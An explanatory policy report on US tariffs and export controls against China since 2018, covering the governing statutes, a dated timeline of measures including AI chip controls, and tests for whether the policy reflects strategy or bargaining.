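# US tariffs and export controls on China in the 2020s: strategy or bargaining?

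## The laws, agencies and main measures since 2018

Since 2018 the United States has put extra tariffs on a large share of the goods it buys from China, and since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Donald Trump began the tariffs in his first term. Joe Biden kept them and added the chip restrictions, and Trump, back in office since January 2025, has changed both many times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026), the stated aim of the tariffs is to address US concerns about Chinese trade practices and foreign policies. Many of those concerns are about China's industrial policy, meaning government action that favours chosen industries through subsidies, cheap credit, procurement, planning or protection.

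People commonly see the US measures either as strategy, a planned response to China's industrial policy, or as bargaining, a set of separate moves that the government adopts to exchange for money, purchases or concessions. Judging between the two takes some knowledge of the law. If a tariff ends after five months, the White House may have changed its mind, or the tariff may only have reached the time limit in its statute.

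### Tariffs and export controls

A tariff is a tax on imports. The company that brings the goods into the United States pays it to Customs and Border Protection, usually as a percentage of the declared value. At 25%, an importer pays $250 on a $1,000 shipment of Chinese lamps. The importer may then raise its prices, accept a lower profit or press the Chinese supplier for a discount, so the cost can fall on its customers, itself or the supplier. Tariffs under different laws often add up, so an importer can owe the ordinary duty, a tariff from 2018 and another from 2026 on the same product, unless an order exempts it.

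An export control requires a government licence before a listed product or technology may go to a given country, company or use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Some controls apply to a product, such as a chip above a certain computing power. Others apply to a customer, and BIS keeps an "Entity List" of foreign organisations for this purpose. Controls can also cover products that a foreign factory makes with US technology. A control's strictness depends largely on how BIS treats licence applications. BIS can presume that it will refuse them or weigh each one on its merits, and it can switch between these policies without changing the list of controlled products.

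A tariff makes trade more expensive and brings in revenue, while an export control can stop a sale altogether. Export controls do not normally raise money, and the Constitution forbids tariffs on exports. In August 2025, however, the Trump administration tied licences for one Nvidia chip to a 15% share of the revenue.

Export controls are also quick to make, because BIS does not have to investigate a foreign practice or hold a hearing first. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the latest chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published, while public comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS can drop a rule just as quickly. In January 2025, in Biden's last days, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, under Trump, BIS announced that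 it would not enforce the rule, though it did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

### The four tariff laws

The Constitution gives Congress the power over tariffs, and in peacetime a president has only the tariff powers that Congress has delegated by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs* (2026) sets out what each statute requires. Presidents have used four of these statutes to impose nearly all of their tariffs on China.

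**Section 301** of the Trade Act of 1974 is the law best suited to complaints about another government's conduct. To act under it, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) must find that a foreign country is violating a trade agreement, or that its practices are unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and burden US commerce. USTR can open a case itself. It must ask the foreign government for consultations and let interested parties present their views. The deadline is usually twelve months, depending on the type of case, but USTR can move much faster. On March 12, 2026, it opened an investigation into how 60 economies handle goods made with forced labour, and it announced the resulting tariffs on July 23.

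Section 301 sets no maximum tariff rate. A tariff imposed under it lapses after four years unless a US industry that benefits asks to keep it, and USTR can renew it any number of times. USTR can also change or end a tariff, subject to the president's direction, when it judges the action "no longer appropriate". Importers challenged the later rounds of the first Trump tariffs on China, but in 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears tariff appeals, held that this wording lets USTR raise tariffs as well as cut them. The importers won only an order that USTR explain its reasoning better, and the tariffs stayed in place.

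**Section 232** of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers products, whatever country they come from. The Secretary of Commerce must find that an article is imported in such quantities or circumstances that the imports "threaten to impair the national security". The Secretary has 270 days to report, the president then has 90 days to decide, and action must follow within 15 days of the decision, so the full procedure can take just over a year. The law puts few limits on the president, who may ignore the Secretary's recommendations and set tariffs at any rate and for any length of time.

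Courts have also been lenient about the deadlines. Trump doubled the steel tariff on Turkey five months after the original order, and the Federal Circuit upheld the increase. The car tariffs of March 2025 rest on an investigation that ended in 2019. The president can lower or lift these tariffs, often as part of a deal with a particular country. Congress has a special procedure for overriding them only when they apply to petroleum, and the president can veto the resolution.

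**Section 122** of the Trade Act of 1974 requires no investigation, and a president can use it within hours. The president must point to "fundamental international payments problems", such as a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit. The law allows a surcharge of at most 15%, for at most 150 days unless Congress extends it by law. It leaves the president little room to set different rates for different products or countries, which makes it a poor tool for singling out China.

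Whether an ordinary trade deficit qualifies under Section 122 is disputed. Congress wrote the law after Richard Nixon's 10% surcharge of 1971, when foreign claims on dollars were draining US gold reserves. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) presents evidence that a balance-of-payments deficit was then a different measure from a trade deficit, though a trade deficit could contribute to it. No president used the law until February 2026. The administration indicated it would use the new surcharge's 150 days to conduct investigations under Sections 232 and 301. It announced the forced-labour tariffs the day before the surcharge expired, as WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported.

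**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** of 1977 (IEEPA) was the fastest of the four laws to use and the least restrictive. The president had to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The Congressional Research Service noted, while the tariffs were still in force, that no agency had to investigate or make findings. The law did not mention tariffs, so it set no limit on rates. A president can end such an emergency at will, and Congress can end it by a joint resolution, which the president may veto. Trump used the law for his broadest tariffs of 2025, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. He still uses it to deny duty-free entry to parcels worth up to $800.

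### Who decides

On paper, the division of labour is fairly clear. USTR runs Section 301 cases and leads trade negotiations. Commerce runs Section 232 investigations and, through BIS, export controls. The president decides whether to act under Sections 232 and 122 and can direct USTR under Section 301. Congress can amend or repeal any of these laws, but the president can veto the bill, so Congress normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to take a power back.

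The Treasury has no formal part in the tariff statutes described above, but it has become central to China policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiates with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and announced the latest extension of the trade truce. The department now also has a role in export controls. In its press release on the November 2026 chip rule, BIS (2026) took the unusual step of describing its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

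### The purchase deal of 2020 and the truce of 2025

Two agreements with China sit among the unilateral measures. Trump and the Chinese vice premier Liu He signed the first, known as the Phase One agreement, on January 15, 2020. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in US goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the level of 2017. The promise came with sub-targets:

- about $78 billion for manufactured goods
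- $52 billion for energy
- $38 billion for services
- $32 billion for farm products

China also made commitments on intellectual property, technology transfer, financial services and its currency. The agreement left Chinese subsidies and state-owned companies largely untouched.

In return, the United States cut one set of its tariffs from 15% to 7.5% and called off another that was about to start. It kept the 25% tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods. The deal needed no vote in Congress because USTR could make the cuts under its power to modify a Section 301 action. The deal had no outside arbiter. A side that thought the other was cheating could complain, negotiate and finally put tariffs back. China bought only about three-fifths of the promised total, in a period that included the pandemic. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into China's compliance in October 2025, more than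 five years after the signing.

A few days later Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to what is now known as the truce. The United States lowered its tariffs on Chinese goods. It also suspended for a year its port fees on Chinese ships and a rule that extended export controls to the subsidiaries of listed companies. China suspended new controls on its exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of US soybeans a year from 2026.

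The truce was due to end on November 10, 2026. On September 23 Bessent announced an extension to January 10, 2027, and said the two governments were exploring "a bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). China extended its own suspensions on November 9. Washington also extended its suspensions of the port fees and the subsidiaries rule, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

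### The measures in order

Specific days in the table are when a measure was signed, announced or published in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. The exception is the last chip rule, which is listed under the day it took effect. "ECRA" stands for the Export Control Reform Act.

| Date | President | Law or basis | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8, 2018 | Trump | Section 232 | 25% tariff on steel and 10% on aluminium from most countries |
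| June 20, 2018 | Trump | Section 301 | First list of Chinese goods for a 25% tariff, after a finding on technology transfer |
| September 21, 2018 | Trump | Section 301 | 10% tariff on a further $200 billion of Chinese goods; 25% from May 2019 |
| May 2019 | Trump | ECRA | Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, added to the Entity List |
| August 20, 2019 | Trump | Section 301 | Tariffs on most remaining Chinese goods, in two stages; the second never took effect |
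| January 15, 2020 | Trump | Executive agreement | Phase One purchase deal |
| September 8, 2022 | Biden | Section 301 | Continuation of the 2018–19 tariffs on China |
| October 2022 | Biden | ECRA | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Biden | ECRA | Stricter chip thresholds; licences for more destinations |
| September 18, 2024 | Biden | Section 301 | Higher tariffs on selected Chinese goods, including 100% on electric vehicles |
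| December 2024 | Biden | ECRA | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Biden | ECRA | AI Diffusion Rule |
| February 1, 2025 | Trump | IEEPA | 10% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl; 20% from March |
| February 10, 2025 | Trump | Section 232 | 25% tariff on steel and aluminium, without country exemptions; 50% from June |
| March 26, 2025 | Trump | Section 232 | 25% tariff on cars and car parts |
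| April 2, 2025 | Trump | IEEPA | Tariffs of 10% or more on nearly all countries; 125% for China within days, 10% from May |
| April 2025 | Trump | ECRA | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, a model for the Chinese market |
| May 2025 | Trump | ECRA | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Trump | ECRA | Licences for H20 sales to China, with 15% of revenue for the US government |
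| September 2025 | Trump | ECRA | Extension of controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones |
| October 2025 | Trump | Section 301 | Port fees on Chinese ships |
| October 30, 2025 | Trump | Executive arrangement | The truce |
| December 29, 2025 | Trump | Section 301 | Tariffs on Chinese semiconductors from June 2027, at a rate to be announced |
| January 14, 2026 | Trump | Section 232 | Tariff on certain semiconductors |
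| January 2026 | Trump | ECRA | Case-by-case review of licences for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 |
| February 20, 2026 | Trump | Section 122 | 10% surcharge on most imports; end of the IEEPA tariffs |
| March 11, 2026 | Trump | Section 301 | Investigation of excess capacity in 16 economies |
| March 12, 2026 | Trump | Section 301 | Investigation of forced-labour imports in 60 economies |
| July 23, 2026 | Trump | Section 301 | Forced-labour tariffs, 12.5% for Chinese goods |
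| September 23, 2026 | Trump | Executive arrangement | Extension of the truce to January 10, 2027 |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump | ECRA | Chip rule on remote access through data centres abroad; repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| November 25, 2026 | Trump | Section 301 | Excess-capacity findings on 14 economies; proposed tariff of up to 20% on most Chinese goods |

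## What each reading claims and how to test it

US tariffs and export controls on China can be read as parts of a strategic plan or as bargaining chips to be traded in negotiations. Both readings have serious defenders, including some of the officials who made the policy. A list of the measures cannot settle which reading is right, because most of them could have been adopted for either purpose.

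### The case for strategy

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest statement of a plan on September 16, 2022, about three weeks before BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He placed export controls within a wider technology policy that also covered public investment, the recruitment of scientists and engineers, and cooperation with allies. That year's restrictions on Russia had persuaded him that controls could harm an adversary as well as keep technology out of its hands. The timing supports the strategy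 reading, because Sullivan stated the aim before BIS issued rules that fit it.

Sullivan's speech at the Brookings Institution the next spring, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), was broader. He argued that American industry had been hollowed out while China subsidised older sectors such as steel and newer ones such as clean energy "at a massive scale". He proposed public investment at home, similar investment by allies, and tight restrictions on a few technologies, which he called "a small yard and high fence". He denied that the United States was cutting off trade.

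The speech supports the strategy reading less well than its admirers suggest. Sullivan justified the chip controls on grounds of military security, not Chinese subsidies, so they answer China's industrial policy only indirectly, by holding back industries that Beijing supports. He also did not discuss the tariffs on Chinese goods that Biden had inherited and kept. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, liked the diagnosis but complained, in a set of reactions published by Brookings, that the administration would not apply it to China, where he thought full decoupling essential. The speech was also an attempt to persuade, and the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Jake Sullivan on International Economics and Industrial Policy* (2023) noted that it seemed to be aimed at Congress, trading partners and policy experts at once.

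The nearest thing to a written plan for the tariffs is *A User's Guide to Restructuring the Global Trading System* (Miran 2024). Stephen Miran wrote it as a strategist at an investment firm, before he became chairman of Trump's Council of Economic Advisers. He traces the decline of US manufacturing to an overvalued dollar, which stays high because the rest of the world wants dollars as reserves. He argues that tariffs could recover some of the cost. For China, he suggests that Washington publish a list of demands and raise tariffs by two percentage points a month until Beijing meets them. He also describes an idea Scott Bessent had before becoming Treasury secretary: sort countries into groups by their currency policies, trade terms and security ties, give each group its own tariff rate, and tell governments how to move to a better one. Washington could press allies that wanted a low rate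 to put up tariffs against China too.

Miran wrote that the paper was "not policy advocacy" and gave only his own views. The paper shows that people close to Trump had thought about tariffs as a system, but not that Trump adopted that system. In April 2025, US tariffs on China jumped to 125% within days, far faster than the two points a month the paper described.

In office, Trump's trade officials have insisted on continuity. In July 2026, five months after the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, the trade representative Jamieson Greer told senators that the legal authorities had changed "but the trade strategy has not". He said its goals were to rebuild industry, raise workers' wages and shrink the trade deficit (*Opening Statement by Ambassador Greer Before the Senate Finance Committee*). In May, he had said he expected "always" to see a higher average tariff on China because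 of overcapacity (California Insider, *US Says Decades of Trying to Convince Beijing to Rectify Trade Practices Largely Failed*). If he meant it, part of the tariff is not open to negotiation. But Greer does not promise to change China's system. He said in December 2025 that the two countries "should trade", though the trade "needs to be managed" (Golden, 2025, *China's overcapacity problem 'doesn't mean we can't trade together'*).

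Bessent's remarks also suggest a reason for the truce. Kelly and Hirson recount in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade and Technology?* that he spoke of an "equilibrium" with China after the Busan meeting, and around the same time gave the United States 18 to 24 months to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. On this reading, the truce gives the United States time to do so, until between April and October 2027. In *Trump's strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake* (2026), Ely Ratner, a Pentagon official under Biden, argues that pausing until the United States is stronger will fail because China will not hold back in return, though he grants that the idea is tempting.

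The best outside version of the strategy reading is by Peter Harrell of Georgetown University. Harrell (2026), in *Making Sense of Trump's Trade Policy*, does not deny the chaos but sorts the tariffs by purpose:

- The broad tariffs of 15% to 20% on most trading partners mainly raise revenue, since they are too low to bring much production of clothes or household goods to the United States.
- The Section 232 tariffs on cars, steel and similar products are there to bring factories home.
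- The higher rates on China serve geopolitical competition.

A month later the Supreme Court removed the legal basis of the broad tariffs, so Greer's claim of continuity matters to Harrell's argument too. Harrell's version of strategy also includes deals. In his account, Trump prefers contracts with individual countries to common rules, and does not much mind whether a foreign company pays the tariff or wins an exemption by promising to build a factory.

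### The case for bargaining

In *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026), Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University, makes the strongest case on the other side. She notes that Trump asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China and settled for 15%, and that the figure rose to 25% for the H200, a more capable chip. She accepts that there is a real debate about whether selling chips to China slows its own chip industry or helps its AI companies. But she argues that the administration is selling access instead of having that debate, and that a fee does nothing to reduce a military risk.

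She then argues that a dealmaking president would want weak agencies, because formally reviewed security rules are hard to give away in a negotiation and the officials who write and defend them get in the way. On her account, the departures and dismissals at BIS preserve the president's freedom to bargain. The move from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case licensing has a similar effect, because each sale becomes something to negotiate. Companies have noticed, and Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025.

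The other main argument is about timing. In *Sorting Out the United States–China Relationship*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, William Reinsch observes that tariffs and export controls went up and down in step with progress in the trade talks. A plan to counter Chinese subsidies would not explain this, since the subsidies did not rise and fall with the talks.

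Scott Kennedy, also of CSIS and a critic journalists often turn to, told Reuters in a story carried by The Standard (2026) that the administration first used tariffs to try to force major concessions, and that after this failed "there has been no coherent Plan B". He is describing a strategy that failed, which is different from having none. Two months earlier, in CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026), he called the high tariffs "part of a strategy" to cut the trade deficit and bring manufacturing home, and said the results were lukewarm and perhaps negative.

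The bargaining reading is weakest at explaining measures that nobody has offered to lift in exchange for concessions. For example, most of the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods have outlasted one purchase deal and two changes of president.

### Positions in between

Some people answer the charge of incoherence by saying that leverage is itself the strategy. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Reuters that using the US consumer market as leverage had let America negotiate from strength. In *Trump's China Policy Is Incoherent. That May Be the Point* (2026), Kurt Campbell, who helped run Biden's Asia policy, takes the idea seriously without endorsing it. He sees both advantages and disadvantages in Trump's unpredictability, according to Foreign Policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game shortly before the tariffs of April 2025 and concluded that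 heavy tariffs could create the leverage to reset world trade. CNAS's *A Year After Liberation Day, Can Trump's Trade Wars Be Salvaged?* (2026) found that the tariffs had instead led to a rupture with allies and sharp Chinese retaliation.

This position is reasonable up to a point. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* compares the 2025 trade talks to arms control, in which a government gives up weapons as part of a plan. So a deal is not in itself evidence against strategy. But the government has to want something specific from its leverage, and what it gets has to serve its stated goal. Otherwise any concession would fit the claim, and no outcome could count against it.

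The political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, whose work Bauerle Danzman draws on, offer a darker version. They argue that the deals are themselves the strategy and that their central purpose is to enrich the president's circle. If they are right, US policy has a consistent purpose, but it is not a response to Chinese industrial policy, so their view belongs with the bargaining reading.

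Others think that only some administrations or instruments had a plan. Bauerle Danzman herself holds this view. She writes that all three administrations since 2017 used export controls and investment screening, but for different ends, and that Biden's clear aim was the largest possible lead in critical technologies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs sees a break within Trump's second term, describing a "quiet rejection of strategic competition" after the two sides backed down in 2025. One could also argue that Biden planned his chip controls but inherited most of his tariffs.

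The last group sees rival plans within the US government. In a CSIS essay on US-China relations, Reinsch describes officials who want to stop China from catching up by almost any means, working for a president who thinks he and Xi could settle much of the dispute in person. Kelly and Hirson found that those officials had been sidelined by the end of 2025 but were ready to return if the truce failed. Such a government can issue a carefully reasoned export control one month and trade it away the next, even if nobody in it has changed their mind.

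### What would make the policy coherent

Reinsch and Kennedy both use the word "coherent", and Harrell uses it to reach the opposite verdict, so the word needs a definition. A policy is coherent if the government has stated its goals, the policy's instruments serve those goals, and the instruments do not undo each other.

Stating ends is easy, and both administrations have done it. The second condition is harder to meet. Taxing Chinese toys, for example, does little about Chinese dominance in batteries. The third depends on whether one measure defeats the purpose of another, and whether anyone in charge then chooses between them. Joseph Majkut gave a good example of conflicting measures at the February 2026 CSIS event. The Trump administration wants more gas exports and a bigger power grid for data centres, but its tariffs on steel and electrical equipment make pipelines, export terminals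 and transformers more expensive. Majkut had not seen this stop any projects, so it is more like the friction found in every large government than an outright contradiction.

Good or bad results are poor evidence for either reading. A coherent policy can have several aims, use temporary measures, and still fail. Biden's chip controls had a clear aim and detailed rules, yet Reinsch argues that their fixed performance limits sped up China's efforts to develop its own technology. A policy without a plan can also produce something its makers wanted. The US goods deficit with China fell by 32% in 2025, to $202 billion, in a year of abrupt policy reversals. That year was not a clear success, however, because the United States also lost 91,000 manufacturing jobs between February and December. A series of good deals could leave the United States better off than a consistent plan built on a mistake.

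### Why a tariff cannot do everything at once

Trump's officials have defended tariffs as protection for American factories, as revenue and as leverage. A tariff can do a little of each, but succeeding at one makes it less effective at the others.

Suppose Americans import $100 million of Chinese lamps a year and the government taxes them at 25%. If imports stay the same, the government collects $25 million. If the tariff protects American producers well enough to cut imports by four-fifths, it collects $5 million. If the government then drops the tariff in return for Chinese purchases of soybeans, it collects nothing, and an American who built a lamp factory in the meantime has lost the protection that justified the investment.

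Miran works through the conflict between revenue and protection with a simple formula. The price that an American importer pays is

*p*ₘ = *e*(1 + *τ*)*p*ₓ

where *p*ₓ is the exporter's price in its own currency, *e* is the number of dollars that one unit of that currency buys, and *τ* is the tariff rate. Start with *e* at 1 and no tariff. Now add a 10% tariff, and let the foreign currency fall by 10%. The importer pays 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times the old price, slightly less than before. The Treasury collects its revenue and American prices do not rise, but the importer has no reason to look for another supplier, so no production moves. If the currency does not fall, the importer pays 10% more and does have a reason. Trade then shifts over time, and the revenue shrinks. As he puts it, "One must choose between higher prices and rebalancing trade."

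Miran believes that in the first trade war the currency mostly adjusted to the tariffs. The average tariff on Chinese goods rose by 17.9 percentage points, and the Chinese currency fell by 13.7%. He acknowledges that studies of individual products found instead that the prices importers paid rose by about the amount of the tariff. This dispute is over who paid the tariffs, and it doesn't settle whether they were strategy or bargaining.

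Using tariffs as leverage creates another conflict. A negotiator gains from doubt about what the president will do next, as Miran says of Trump's first term, while a company deciding where to build a factory needs to know the tariff years ahead. Miran's monthly schedule is meant to provide both leverage and predictability, since companies could see future tariffs in advance and China could stop the increases by making concessions. It works only if the United States demands the right concessions. If China ended the subsidies that made protection necessary, the United States could drop the tariff with little harm to its factories. If the United States dropped the tariff in exchange for soybean purchases instead, its factories would face the same subsidised competitors without protection. An observer can therefore learn more from what Washington demands than from its willingness to negotiate.

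The 145% rate of April 2025 shows how the aims can conflict. According to CNAS (2025), it was designed to stop trade, make manufacturers leave China and force Xi to submit. A tariff that stops trade raises no money. Manufacturers also have little reason to move if the tariff may soon be lifted, and most of the increase was gone by mid-May.

A government can avoid much of this by using a separate tariff for each aim, as Harrell thinks Trump has done. It then has to keep the tariffs meant to protect factories out of negotiations.

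### Six tests

The tests below are useful only where the two readings lead one to expect different things.

| Test | Evidence against the strategy reading | Evidence against the bargaining reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do tariffs fall on the industries China supports? | Subsidised industries and ordinary goods face much the same rates | Subsidised industries face the highest rates, and keep them when China offers concessions elsewhere |
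| 2. Does the government trade export controls for other concessions? | It loosens a control for something unrelated to the risk it named | It keeps a control that China has offered a good price to remove |
| 3. Does it hold or sell the limit on AI chips for China? | It allows stronger chips in return for money or goodwill | The limit stays, or moves only by a published technical rule |
| 4. Do measures last? | It drops measures early, by choice, with their aim unmet | It renews measures after the talks that they might have served |
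| 5. Does the government act on one plan? | Agencies contradict each other and nobody settles the matter | Agencies' measures follow from a common aim through regular review |
| 6. Do investment at home and terms for allies fit the aim? | It cuts the investment that the plan needs, or drives allies away | It builds up, at home and with allies, supplies of the goods it restricts |

**Tariff targets.** High tariffs on Chinese electric cars or solar panels are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem, because a negotiator who knows Beijing cares about these goods might also target them. The tariff gap between supported industries and other goods is good evidence of a plan only if it remains after a negotiation.

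**Trades of export controls.** When China threatened to cut off rare earths, even a government with a firm plan might have had to give up a lesser control to keep its factories running. That defence is believable if the government then uses the time it gained to find other suppliers, so the result of this test depends partly on the sixth.

**The AI chip limit.** This limit gets its own test because its stated aim is unusually precise and the rules express the limit as a number, total processing performance, which measures a chip's computing power. Relaxing the limit could still be strategic, because under the older policy that Sullivan rejected, Washington deliberately let rivals buy technology that was a generation or two behind. The test is whether a stated technical reason or a payment explains the change.

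A test based on duration should count only endings that the government chose, which excludes the court ruling against the IEEPA tariffs and the expiry of the Section 122 surcharge. Tariffs are politically hard to remove, so a tariff's survival is not proof of a plan. Harrell points out that Biden criticised Trump's tariffs as a candidate and then kept most of them as president. A deliberate renewal with stated reasons is better evidence of a plan than a tariff the government merely left in place.

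**One plan.** Disagreement inside a government is normal, and it is compatible with a plan if someone with authority decides and the agencies then follow. Contradictory decisions that remain in force at the same time are harder to reconcile with a plan.

**Investment and allies.** Tariff protection is wasted if nobody builds the factory, and chip controls are less effective if other countries sell China the same equipment. This test measures the government against an aim in the Trump administration's own National Security Strategy, "consolidating our alliance system into an economic group", which Hudson Institute (2026) noted when it hosted Greer.

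### How to score the results

Tariffs and export controls need separate scores because different officials make them under different laws and for different stated reasons. The Biden and second Trump administrations also need separate scores. A single verdict on "US policy in the 2020s" would lump together controls that were planned and controls that were sold, and wouldn't describe either accurately. Trump's first term is useful mainly as a comparison, since both later administrations inherited its tariffs. The first test applies only to tariffs, the second and third only to export controls, and the rest to both.

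The tests should not count equally, because a result is stronger evidence for one reading the more surprising it would be under the other. A government would raise tariffs before a summit whether it was pursuing a strategy or bargaining, so a tariff increase then does almost nothing to distinguish the two. Keeping an export control despite a generous offer is stronger evidence of strategy, because it is hard to explain as bargaining.

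Some evidence counts against both readings. In February 2026 the Pentagon put leading Chinese technology companies on a blacklist, then withdrew the list about an hour later with little explanation. Nobody has identified a plan this served or a concession it won. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that Trump "makes decisions in the moment, unconstrained by a broader strategy". Such decisions may be improvised, so disproving the strategy reading would not prove the bargaining one.

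### Common mistakes

A reversal should count as a tactic only if officials said beforehand what they wanted for it, or if they got something in return. On May 9, 2025, before talks with China began in Geneva, Trump proposed on social media cutting the tariff to about 80%. The White House presented this as the "Art of the Deal". An article published by the Washington International Trade Association notes that tariff cuts normally come at the end of a negotiation, whereas this one was a concession made to start the talks.

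Officials in Washington can also have different aims, though people write as if the government were one person. The Commerce Department defended the rule extending export controls to subsidiaries as closing a loophole, and the officials who wrote it may not have known that others would give it up. The rule can look like a bargaining chip in hindsight because the government suspended it after Busan.

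The choice of dates can reverse the conclusion. Greer told the Senate that the US goods deficit had fallen by 24% in the twelve months to May 2026, compared with the twelve months before. The earlier period included the rush to import goods ahead of the 2025 tariffs, which made the later fall look larger. In the same statement he said the deficit had risen by just under 3% in calendar year 2025. Judging US policy by a single month is similarly misleading, because it looked like an all-out economic offensive against China in April 2025 and like an effort to make peace that November.

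Finally, the severity of a measure is poor evidence of whether it is part of a plan. A 145% tariff is harsher than a 25% one, but companies can't tell from the rate what the tariff is for or how long to expect it to last. Loosening a control can also be part of a plan. Reinsch would prefer to return to controls that ease in stages as American technology advances, and to spread US technology widely through the rest of the world. That policy would be softer than Biden's, but it could be just as deliberate.

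## First test: whether tariffs fall on the industries China supports

The Chinese government supports some industries far more than others. The first test is whether US tariffs are higher on goods from the industries it supports most, and whether any higher rates remained after negotiations.

### What China supports

The best-known plan is Made in China 2025, which China's cabinet issued in May 2015. It covers ten industries:

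- information technology, including chips
- machine tools and robots
- aerospace
- ships
- railways
- electric and other low-emission cars
- power equipment
- farm machinery
- new materials
- medicines and medical devices

Under the plan's targets, Chinese suppliers would provide 40% of core components and materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Foreign suppliers objected because their share would have to shrink. Chinese officials mostly stopped using the plan's name after the US complaints of 2018, but the support continued. *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, treats the plan as one part of a "lattice of sectoral plans".

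In its October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. It also wanted manufacturing to keep a reasonable share of the economy, although many foreign economists would like China to consume more and produce less.

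China's central and local governments support companies with grants, tax breaks and cheap land. State investment funds buy shares in companies, and the national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in May 2024. State-owned banks lend at lower rates than a commercial lender would charge for the same risk, particularly to state-owned companies.

This support can create excess capacity, meaning more factory capacity than demand would sustain without state aid. Suppose a factory can make 1,000 solar panels a day but can sell only 700 at a price that covers its costs. Without aid, the owner would close a production line. If the city government covers the losses and a state bank renews the loan, the factory can keep making 1,000 and sell the extra 300 abroad at a loss. A foreign competitor without such help may have to close first, even if it is more efficient.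 Chinese local governments also compete to host favoured industries, so several cities may build factories that make the same product.

*China Shock 2.0* (2025), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress, argues that Xi's economic plan depends on foreign markets to absorb China's surplus production. The commission expects these exports to damage industries abroad and give Beijing more control over critical supply chains. If that is right, the US has both commercial and security reasons to protect some industries.

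### How large the support is

Estimates of China's spending on industrial policy differ by a factor of more than two. *Red Ink*, a 2022 CSIS report, put it at no less than 1.73% of GDP in 2019, or about $248 billion. That share was more than twice South Korea's, the next-highest among the economies compared. *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimated about 4% of GDP a year. Cash subsidies made up about half of that, and most of the rest was tax relief.

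Much of the difference comes from method. CSIS counted only the support it could document and price, so its figure is a minimum. The IMF economists started with the subsidies and tax benefits that listed companies report and estimated a total for the whole economy, which is more complete but depends more on assumptions. Both have trouble valuing cheap credit, because that requires guessing the interest rate a company would have paid without state backing. Neither total includes the value of rules that keep foreign competitors out of the Chinese market.

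The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead compares support with the revenue of large manufacturers. It found that, relative to revenue, companies in China receive three to eight times as much support as companies in its mostly rich member countries. This figure cannot be compared with a share of GDP, but it is closer to what a foreign competitor experiences.

Chinese support is unusually large by all of these estimates. None of them gives a tariff rate, and a national total is of little use for this test because tariffs meant to counter the support would have to vary with how much each industry receives.

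### The lists of 2018 and the increases of 2024

The industries covered by the first US tariffs closely matched those in China's plans. USTR drew up the lists in mid-2018 by first identifying products that benefit from Chinese industrial policies, including Made in China 2025. It removed those whose loss would disrupt the US economy, ranked the rest by how easily Americans could buy them elsewhere, and chose the products with the least effect on consumers. The lists covered about $50 billion of imports, including aircraft parts, machinery, robots and chips, but left out mobile phones and televisions.

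As the dispute grew, the tariffs matched the industries China supports less closely. China retaliated, and Trump responded in September 2018 with a tariff on another $200 billion of goods, including furniture, handbags and seafood. The next round, in 2019, reached clothing and shoes. By then the choice of goods depended less on Chinese subsidies than on how much trade was left to tax.

The Phase One deal of January 2020 is a better guide to US priorities, because Washington had to choose what to give up. The deal halved the tariff on clothing and shoes but kept the 25% tariff on machinery and chips. This supports reading the tariffs as strategy rather than bargaining, though the 25% tariff also stayed on furniture and handbags.

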